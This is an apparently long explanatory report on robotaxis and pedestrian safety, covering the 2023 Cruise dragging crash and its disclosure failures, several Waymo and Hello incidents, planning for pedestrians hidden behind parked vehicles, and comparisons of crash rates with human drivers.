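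In one task, the car had to respond to a person crossing away from a crosswalk. The team ran 33 versions of this task three times each, and the car hit the person in 78 of the 99 runs. In the other 21, it avoided a collision but drove in a way the team classed as aggressive. When the person used a crosswalk, there were no collisions in 150 runs.

The team bypassed the perception software and gave the car the true position of everything around it, so a failure to recognize the person can't explain this. The fault must lie in what the software predicted or in how it responded. The difference between the two tasks closely resembles Uber's design, which assumed people would cross only at crosswalks. But the crossings may also have differed in difficulty, so location may not explain the whole difference. In other tests, when an aggressive driver failed to give way, Autoware did not slow until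 that driver's car was already in its path. If it treated jaywalkers the same way, it would often have braked too late.

The result applies to Autoware, not to commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues say that Autoware may not match systems such as Waymo's, and their other results show a clear difference. In simulated city traffic, Autoware crashed about three times every 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, would have around 12,000 crashes a week.

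The team deliberately included many high-risk crossings, in which avoiding the person took harder braking than human drivers usually need, so 78 in 99 is also not the chance that Autoware would hit an ordinary jaywalker. The team left out only the trivial cases and those that required harder braking than any human driver in its data had managed.

The same team tested a commercial system, version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, in a Model 3 on a test track. In five tests at different levels of risk, a child-sized dummy crossed away from a crosswalk in front of the car, which was travelling at about 20 mph. The Tesla used its own sensors and passed all five. This shows that it could handle such a crossing, but five tests are too few to show how reliably. A system that failed a quarter of such tests would still have about a 24% chance of passing five in a row.

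## The pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, and had no passengers. It braked, hit her, ran over her and stopped. Then it set off again to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

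The main evidence is a filing by Cruise (2024) that contains two investigations the company paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Exponent relied on information from Cruise, and many passages in the public copy of its analysis are blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two accounts and advised readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

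### The first impact

The robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan Sentra. After the light turned green, the woman stepped onto the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking first, and later fled.

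The times below come from Exponent and Koopman, and count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
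| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for half a minute before she reached the Nissan's lane. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predictions indicated a collision between her and the Nissan. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, not what might happen if they hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It finally braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but it did not identify this as the same person.

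Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her if it had started braking by the time she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking slightly later would only have made the impact less severe. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds earlier, so the software had time to react to that collision. Yet Exponent says the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had done so. This is hard to reconcile with its own figure, unless the redacted calculations explain the difference.

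Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman. It assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, and the Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Adding the response and braking times makes stopping look harder than it was, because a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time. By Exponent's 0.78-second limit, a driver who braked within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's collision would have stopped in time. That is close to the fastest response Exponent assumed, so most drivers would probably have hit her, but a quick one might not have.

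Koopman puts more weight on the robotaxi's earlier acceleration. It gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but speeding up left the car little margin if she turned back, and Koopman thinks it may have broken a California rule on approaching pedestrians in crosswalks. The rule requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety, so a lawyer could argue it either way. As in Santa Monica, a lower speed before the emergency would have made the reaction time matter less.

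### Why the car moved again

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after many collisions and to stay still after others. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). On Exponent's account, the software chose wrongly in this way:

1. The car sensed an impact. To work out which side had been hit, the software looked up where it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand.
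2. The woman was low on the ground in front of the car, where the lidars could hardly see her. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in their view.
3. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software recorded a side impact.
4. The software treated a side impact as less serious than a frontal one. It ordered a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was.
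5. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software concluded that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop, and drove on.

Exponent calls the software's mistaken detection of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. Both were probably necessary for the dragging, since with a correct map the software would have registered that the car was already in an acceptable place to stop.

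The missing "pedestrian" label made no difference at this stage, because Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable road user when it chose how to respond to a collision. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's software had discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when the label changed. Both cars, however, had recorded enough in the preceding seconds to show that a person was in danger. Cruise's car had tracked a woman until a vehicle hit her a few feet away, lost track of her, and then hit something itself. Koopman argues that this history alone should have kept the car from moving without human approval.

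The car started moving again one twentieth of a second after stopping. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped dragging her only because her body held it back, making one rear wheel turn out of step with the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

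Exponent reached a much clearer conclusion about how a human driver would have compared in the dragging than in the first impact. It found that an alert and attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver might well have hit the woman but would not have dragged her.

### Clearing the road or staying still

The car was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, or stable stopped state. Koopman points out that this state need not be the least risky one available. California's definition, which Quinn Emanuel quotes, describes a low-risk state for a vehicle whose automated system has failed or whose human driver has not taken over when asked. Pulling over makes sense when a sensor is faulty, but it can be the worst response when someone may be under the car.

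There are good reasons to move a car out of a traffic lane after an ordinary collision, since another driver may hit it or it may block an ambulance. But NHTSA warned in its recall notice that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. According to Smart Cities Dive, Cruise's cars had drawn complaints about getting stranded and interfering with emergency vehicles almost from the start of service in 2022. Koopman suspects that this criticism influenced the design, though he offers no document that shows it.

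A short wait would have had little downside. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still dragging the pedestrian. One of them later recalled seeing her "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps. If the car had stayed still for ten seconds, somebody could have told it not to move. Koopman recommends such a wait after any detected collision, and says a car should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath it.

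Having a robotaxi wait for a person's decision is only as safe as that person's judgement. Cruise's remote staff reported the crash as a "minor collision", and there is no sign that they called the emergency services, which a bystander did. The remote agent in Austin had time to look at the scene but still gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus. After a collision with a pedestrian, it would be safer for the car to stay still by default and move only after positive confirmation that nobody is in danger.

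In the recall, Cruise updated its collision detection software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The company installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to service. The recall did not require other companies to program their cars the same way. After the Santa Monica collision, a remote agent directed the Waymo car's move to the kerb, which was close to what Koopman had recommended.

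The update did not address how the robotaxi had behaved before it hit the woman. NHTSA had opened an investigation two weeks after the crash into whether Cruise's cars were exercising "appropriate caution" around pedestrians, a phrase it later used about Waymo. It cited two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Cruise's fleet had driven just over five million miles by then, so its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, could plausibly call the crash an extremely rare "edge case". But at Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet with the same defect driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's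 does now, would have about two to 20 such collisions a year.

### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues that the car seemed to have moved with the woman underneath it. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company began briefing officials later that morning. Cruise then disclosed different information to different audiences, according to Quinn Emanuel.

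Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's leaders focused on correcting this, and showed reporters a video that ended when the robotaxi reached the woman. The company also told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Staff wrote that line before they knew the car had dragged her, but kept using it into the afternoon, by which time senior communications staff knew. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, after a local politician disclosed it.

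Notes from a meeting to prepare for Cruise's NHTSA briefing describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". At the briefing, an engineer tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, the regulators did not see all of it, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. An hour later it filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. The follow-up report on 10 October also left it out. Cruise had given a paralegal the main responsibility for both reports, and he said he had not known about the dragging when he wrote the first. Cruise corrected the account only in its 30-day report, after GM urged it to.

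The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the video Cruise showed it at a meeting on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting say they played the whole video, though with glitches. Nobody disputes that Cruise failed to mention the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received a copy of the full video on 13 October.

San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the full video on the same day, with no connection problems. One asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes.

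Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The best support for this finding is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours, which would have been unlikely in a cover-up. But some employees recalled that colleagues were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging, and according to one account, someone said "we dodged a bullet" about it.

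The law firm did not interview any regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

In November 2024, Cruise admitted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The case concerned the written report, and although a bad internet connection could explain why regulators missed part of a video, it could not explain why the report was incomplete.

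### Penalties and the end of the business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars might not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November. Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

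Three financial penalties followed, all of them connected with what Cruise had told the authorities:

- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500 in a settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had originally offered $75,000.
- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million under a consent order. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four that lacked necessary details. The order also required a plan for better reporting and quarterly meetings with the agency for at least two years, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter.
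- The criminal settlement added a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years, on condition that Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it annually.

The penalties totaled just over $2.1 million, a minor loss compared with that of the business. In December 2024, GM said it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand it. Koopman argues that Cruise's handling of the disclosure, more than the crash itself, forced it to shut down its operations. Cruise clearly lost the regulators' trust through the omission, but full disclosure might not have saved its permits, because the DMV's first ground for suspending them was the car's behavior.

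## Collisions and near misses on crowded city streets

The Cruise crash began when a human driver hit a woman with their car and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. Other traffic also hides people from a robotaxi's sensors, as the queue of vehicles did in Santa Monica, and leaves the robotaxi less room and time to respond.

Four incidents between February 2024 and August 2026 involved, or may have involved, at least one of these problems. No investigator appears to have published a final report on any of them, so the table has separate grades for the evidence of what happened and the evidence of why.

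| Incident | Part played by other traffic | Evidence for what happened | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, February 2024 | A truck hid a cyclist | Good | Fair, but mostly from Waymo |
| Zhuzhou, December 2025 | None reported | Good | Weak |
| Venice Boulevard, July 2026 | Another driver's crash spread to the robotaxi | Good | Fair, but mostly from Waymo |
| Noe Valley, August 2026 | Little, though people on foot share the street | Weak, because the accounts conflict | Weak |

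### The cyclist behind the truck

On the afternoon of 6 February 2024, a Waymo was waiting at a four-way stop in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighbourhood. A delivery truck coming the other way had arrived first and was already crossing. According to Waymo's crash report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, the Waymo set off when its turn came. As it passed the back of the truck, a cyclist following the truck turned sharply left into the car's path. The Waymo, travelling at 11 mph, braked heavily but hit the cyclist, who reported minor injuries.

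Police confirmed the collision and its location and said they were still investigating the cause, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxi collides with bicyclist in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighborhood*. Waymo provided the sequence of events and said the cyclist entered the intersection without stopping or yielding. No independent source has confirmed that claim, which puts much of the blame on the cyclist.

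If the Waymo took 0.37 seconds to start braking, as estimated for Santa Monica, and then braked firmly, it needed about 11 feet to stop from 11 mph. The cyclist must therefore have appeared very close to it. The Waymo could have had a better view by waiting for the truck to move clear, which would probably have delayed it by a second or two.

Nyberg and colleagues cite this crash, among others, as evidence that such situations are hard for both humans and robotaxis, since neither side avoided the collision. The argument is weak because the same is true of most collisions. Their own planner might not have prevented this crash, since its guarantee does not cover people who break the rules, as Waymo says the cyclist did.

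The Waymo stayed in place for about a minute after the crash. It then drove on for a short time before a Waymo employee brought it back to the scene. The company did not explain in its report why the car left.

### The Zhuzhou collision

At about 10 a.m. on 6 December 2025, a robotaxi hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, in China's Hunan province, and trapped one of them underneath. Hello, a company best known for shared bicycles, operated the car. Videos show police and bystanders trying to lift it, according to Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025). An industry insider told Caixin that the crash might be the first known in China in which a robotaxi caused serious injury. A hospital confirmed that both pedestrians were in intensive care, according to The Wire China's *A Slow but Steady Acceleration*.

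It is much less clear why the car hit them. Residents said days of heavy street-sprinkling had left the roads slick, as Zhou and Lin reported in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that the car "couldn't stop in time" on the wet road. Even if true, this would not fully explain the crash. If water halves a road's grip, it doubles the braking distance, and a careful planner would slow the car to allow for that. The sprinkling had gone on for days, so Hello had time to adapt.

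It is also uncertain whether the pedestrians were on a crosswalk. The Wire China places them on one, but *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (Ngo, 2025) reports that, according to local authorities, the car had just passed a crosswalk. No published account mentions a vehicle blocking the car's view, so the crash cannot yet count as evidence that crowding was to blame.

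Hello had entered the robotaxi business only in June and started trials in Zhuzhou in August, with 20 to 30 cars on the road each day. Its fleet had covered just over 70,000 kilometres by August without an accident, according to Zhang in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. That distance is too short to show much about serious crashes, which are rare per kilometre even for human drivers. Hello also said that remote drivers could take over its cars at any time, but nobody has reported whether one tried to before this crash.

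A week earlier, a passenger had reported that her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle and drove on for about 200 metres to her destination. Chinese traffic law requires drivers to stop at once after a collision. Hello's customer service told her that a safety operator had intervened, though she had noticed no sign of it.

Hello's service in Zhuzhou stopped after the pedestrian crash. Hello's customer service said the company had suspended it, while The Wire China attributes the suspension to the authorities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026) reports that police later collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car. It listed the service as still suspended in June 2026. The test results would help show whether the road, the software or both were at fault.

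The police finding will also affect who pays. Chinese rules still assume that a human driver is liable. You Yunting, a lawyer in Shanghai, told Zhou and Lin that if police blame the automated car, liability would fall on the company operating it. The lawyer added that it would be difficult to prove a supplier knowingly provided a defective system, because that takes internal data that outsiders rarely get.

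### The crash on Venice Boulevard

At 5:44 a.m. on Sunday 26 July 2026, police received a report of a crash on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles. A woman was in critical condition and four other people complained of pain, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo said that another car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart across the street before swerving into the opposite lane and hitting a Waymo.

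The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* summarises Waymo's crash report to the federal government. The car that had struck the pedestrian crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front left of a Waymo that was driving itself. One of the Waymo's passengers went to hospital with an injury that the report lists as moderate, and another reported a minor one. The Machine Record, a private register, also lists a different report number among its sources for this crash, dated 1 May, almost three months too early. That may be a clerical slip, but it is a reason to check the details against the federal file.

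According to this account, the Waymo never touched the pedestrian. The police had not announced a cause when ABC7 reported the crash, and Waymo is the source for the order of the two impacts. The account is probably right, because the damage to the Waymo's front left fits a collision with a car crossing from the opposite lane.

The street was probably not crowded at that hour on a Sunday. A robotaxi can end up in a crash that someone else starts even with only one other vehicle nearby, although heavier traffic makes this more likely.

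The Waymo may still have been able to reduce the harm to its passengers. If its software had detected the woman with her cart and the car approaching her, it could have predicted a collision, as Cruise's did in 2023, and slowed or moved over before the other driver swerved. Nobody has published the Waymo's speed on Venice Boulevard or what it did in the preceding seconds, so it is impossible to tell whether it had time or room to react.

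### The toddler in Noe Valley

On the morning of 28 August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley neighbourhood with her father, Ben Fisher. A Waymo was waiting at a nearby stop sign, and Fisher said it began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet away. Fisher said afterwards that he thought his child could very easily have been killed.

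Waymo disputed this, saying that the car was already stationary when Fisher moved the stroller into its path and that it had detected the people in the crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell* (Maxwell, 2026) gives both accounts, drawing on reporting by the San Francisco Chronicle.

They agree that the car stopped short of the child, but disagree about whether it would have done so without Fisher. The distance alone is not enough to tell. Under the same assumptions as before, a car that has just pulled away from a stop sign needs about 4 feet to stop from 5 mph and about 10 feet from 10 mph, so the Waymo still had room to stop if its software recognised that it needed to.

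A child lying in the road is small and low, and the Cruise car's lidars could hardly detect a woman on the ground in front of the car. Fisher said the Waymo displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, which supports the company's claim that the car had detected somebody. But the signal may have been a response to Fisher rather than to his daughter. He could not have known how the car would behave, and it was reasonable for him not to wait to find out.

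A passenger in the Waymo also reported the incident to the company. That report and the car's video could show whether the car stopped before or after the stroller arrived, but Waymo does not appear to have released either. Without them, the incident is good evidence that pedestrians can find it hard to predict what a robotaxi will do, but not that this one was dangerous.

### How a planner can allow for hidden people

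Some driving software handles blocked views by assuming there are "phantom" road users where the car's sensors cannot see. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes software that assumes one phantom vehicle in each relevant stretch of hidden lane. Phantom pedestrians are harder to place because pedestrians, unlike vehicles, can be anywhere, including in nearly any gap between parked cars.

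The planner then needs to work out how fast the car can pass each gap. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) developed a speed limit for this, which the car recalculates as it drives. The example below uses a simplified version of their approach with different numbers.

Suppose a robotaxi is passing a parked van on a street with a 25 mph limit, and the nearest place a child could be hiding is 2 metres to the side of the car's path. Graubohm and colleagues note that even young children can run at 10 km/h. A child running at that speed would reach the car's path 0.72 seconds after coming into view.

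If the car is very close when she appears, its front will have gone past before she reaches its path. If it is far away, it has plenty of room to stop. The worst position is in between, where the car would arrive at the same moment as the child. To be safe there, it must be able to stop within the distance it would otherwise have covered in those 0.72 seconds. Using the stopping formula from the Santa Monica calculation, this gives:

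v·t + v²/2a ≤ v·T, so v ≤ 2a(T − t)

T is the time the child needs to reach the car's path, and v, t and a are again the car's speed, braking delay and deceleration. With firm braking of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.37 seconds, the highest safe speed is 2 × 8 × (0.72 − 0.37) = 5.6 metres per second, or about 12.5 mph. At 25 mph the car could hit her at about 18 mph.

The answer depends heavily on how fast the child moves and how close to the car's path she can hide.

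| Distance from hiding place to car's path | Safe speed if she runs at 10 km/h | Safe speed if she moves at 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | None | 12 mph |
| 1.5 metres | 6 mph | 25 mph |
| 2 metres | 12 mph | 38 mph |
| 2.5 metres | 19 mph | 51 mph |

Moving over by half a metre can therefore double the safe speed. On a quiet street the robotaxi can often do this, but on a crowded one oncoming traffic may force it to slow down instead. A wet road with half the grip would halve every speed in the table.

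The calculation leaves out children who run into the side of the car, and it assumes that the software detects the child at once. It also depends on an assumed speed for the child. Graubohm and colleagues point out that Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, moves its child dummy at only 5 km/h when it comes out from behind a parked vehicle. If a child moved at that speed, the robotaxi in the example would not need to slow down. A car could therefore do well in the test and still be going twice as fast as it should for a running child.

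*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between two parked cars. The planner that allowed for hidden people had already slowed when it detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres away, and it stopped to let the person cross. The planner that made no such allowance was still at its original speed when it detected the pedestrian at 5 metres, and it swerved and missed the person by 0.3 metres. The test was fairly easy, because the first planner allowed only for hidden pedestrians moving at up to 0.84 metres per second, which is slower than most people walk.

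### The cost in time and sudden braking

Graubohm and colleagues measured the delay by simulating a car passing three parked recreational vehicles at very close range on a street with a 30 km/h (19 mph) limit. The trip took 16.8 seconds when the car made no allowance for hidden people and 29.1 seconds with the team's example assumptions. With extreme assumptions it took 76 seconds, an average of about 4 mph, which is a brisk walking pace.

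Delays of twelve seconds would add up over a journey, because many city streets have parked vehicles along their whole length. Graubohm and colleagues warn that other road users may not accept cars that drive so slowly. They observe that even prudent human drivers rarely slow down this much beside parked cars, so people already tolerate some risk to hidden children in exchange for faster traffic. A company makes that choice for a whole fleet, while a human driver makes it for one car and may have to defend it after a crash. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable.

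Existing rules give developers little help. A European Union regulation requires an automated car to slow by at least 20 km/h before it hits a pedestrian who emerges from behind an obstacle, but it does not set an approach speed. Graubohm and colleagues think slowing by that much is physically impossible in some cases.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the technology company Mobileye, seems inconsistent about how cautious a car should be near blocked views. Its documentation describes slowing for a possible person behind every obstacle as "too defensive". Yet the rules clear a car of responsibility for hitting a pedestrian who emerges from behind something only if the car stops accelerating once the person is visible and its average speed from then until impact is lower than the pedestrian's. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that this could require cars to drive below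 10 km/h near a blocked view. The Waymo in Santa Monica would probably have failed the speed condition, since it seems to have averaged about 13 mph in its last second and a running child moves at about 7 mph.

Slowing early benefits passengers and the traffic behind. A company can instead add a safety filter, a separate check that overrides the planner when its chosen path becomes unsafe. Nyberg and colleagues warn that if the planner does not account for the filter, the filter can prevent the collision but brake uncomfortably hard. Their planner anticipates what the filter would do and slows gradually, so the filter rarely has to intervene.

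Gentler braking requires lower speeds, however. If the robotaxi in the worked example had to stop for the child at 4 m/s² instead of 8, it could pass the van at no more than 6 mph. A company therefore has to choose between having its cars drive slowly past every blocked view and letting them drive faster while accepting an occasional emergency stop.

An emergency stop can also endanger people behind the robotaxi. In August 2026, an empty Waymo in Denver stopped suddenly in the middle of a street, and three human-driven vehicles crashed in a chain reaction, according to Maxwell. Police found the Waymo was not at fault and cited one of the drivers for following too closely. Maxwell gives no reason for the stop, so it may not have involved a pedestrian.

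## How often robotaxis hit pedestrians compared with human drivers

To measure how often robotaxis hit pedestrians, researchers divide the number of collisions by the miles driven and compare the result with a benchmark, the rate for human drivers in similar conditions. Waymo is the only American operator that publishes enough mileage data for this. Its cars injure pedestrians much less often than the average human driver does, but the public data are too limited to calculate a rate for children near schools.

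### Waymo's count

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries than expected from a human benchmark, a statistically significant difference. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, is Waymo's own research, published in a peer-reviewed journal. It covers the 56.7 million miles the cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of January 2025. The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports the company must file with NHTSA. They based the human benchmark on police-reported crashes and state estimates of miles driven, for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

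Waymo has since extended the count to June 2026. Its cars had seven pedestrian crashes with injuries over 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, or one every 39 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance, or one every 2.9 million miles.

The Santa Monica collision is probably one of the seven, because Waymo reported that the girl had minor injuries. At the end of 2025, Waymo had counted five such crashes in 170.7 million miles, compared with the 66 it expected from human drivers over the same distance. The reduction has stayed almost the same while the mileage has grown by more than half.

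With only seven crashes, chance matters, and the same cars driving the same miles again might well have had four or eleven. The exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a range of 2.8 to 14.4 for the number expected in the long run. If the benchmark of 93 is right, the true reduction is between 84% and 97%. Chance could explain the difference only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

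Waymo counts a crash regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched its car. It therefore doesn't count the near miss in Noe Valley or the robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses.

The benchmark also includes an estimate of unreported human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo concedes that this national estimate may not suit every city, but the correction makes little difference here. Without it, the benchmark would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo would still have had 89% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

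### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published an outside check, *Rise of the machines*, in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's mileage but decided for themselves which crashes to count. They removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported ones to the human total.

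The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many reports described the same event, and combining them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a human was driving, or the event did not meet their definition of a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car.

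The researchers read the company's written account of each of the remaining 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They tried to ignore the car's expensive sensors and company name, since both make a report more likely. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, they judged that nobody would have called the police. If an airbag had gone off, they always counted the crash. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any disagreements. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises the robotaxis' crash count. Even so, they counted only 159 incidents, or 22%.

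Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The difference varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower |
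| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher |

Two crashes are too few to support any conclusion about Austin. The San Francisco figure probably understates Waymo's advantage, because the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself.

The study is much less informative about pedestrians. Across all the companies, including cars with test drivers, 39 of the 736 incidents involved contact with a pedestrian. The researchers judged that 33 of those were too minor for a police report. Of the remaining six, one involved a driverless Waymo. At human drivers' rate, Waymo would have had about four.

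| Source | Driverless miles | Pedestrian crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 5 | 66 | 92% fewer (82% to 98% fewer) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer (84% to 97% fewer) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021 to 2024 | 50 million | 1 | 4.2 | 76% fewer (97% fewer to 69% more) |

The intervals in the two Waymo rows ignore any uncertainty in the human benchmark. The result in the last row is consistent with Waymo hitting pedestrians much less often than human drivers do, but also with it hitting them more often. That result also depends on a few judgements about which minor incidents to count. If the researchers had counted three more of Waymo's, its rate would have matched the human rate.

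Those judgements rest on the companies' own written accounts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model apply a similar test to a larger set of reports and compared its answers with the fields that companies fill in separately. Those fields recorded an injury in 241 crashes. The model decided that 20 of these did not pass the test, and in 18 of the 20 the written account never mentioned the injury. A person relying mainly on the written accounts could miss some of the same crashes. Teoh and colleagues also found a sign that they may have included too many crashes, since the reports mentioned police involvement in only 68% of those they had classed as definitely reportable.

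Combining the two methods gives a stricter test of Waymo's pedestrian figure. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 0.084 pedestrian crashes per million miles, about a quarter of Waymo's benchmark. At that rate, they would have had 23 in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. Waymo had seven, which is 69% fewer, with an interval of 37% to 88%. This is a rough comparison across different years and cities, but it suggests that Waymo's advantage with pedestrians is real, even if the 93% figure is too high.

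### Zoox, Tesla, Cruise and Chinese operators

No comparable rate exists for the other operators because American companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that without mileage, it is impossible to know how often these operators' vehicles crash.

Zoox had ten crashes that met the IIHS test. Every incident recorded as driverless in the federal file involved Waymo or Cruise, so Zoox's ten apparently happened with a person on board and don't show how its cars drive on their own.

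Tesla publishes safety statistics, but CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* calls them largely useless because they are too broad and the comparison group is too generic. The five track tests that a Tesla passed with a child-sized dummy don't measure how often Teslas crash on real streets.

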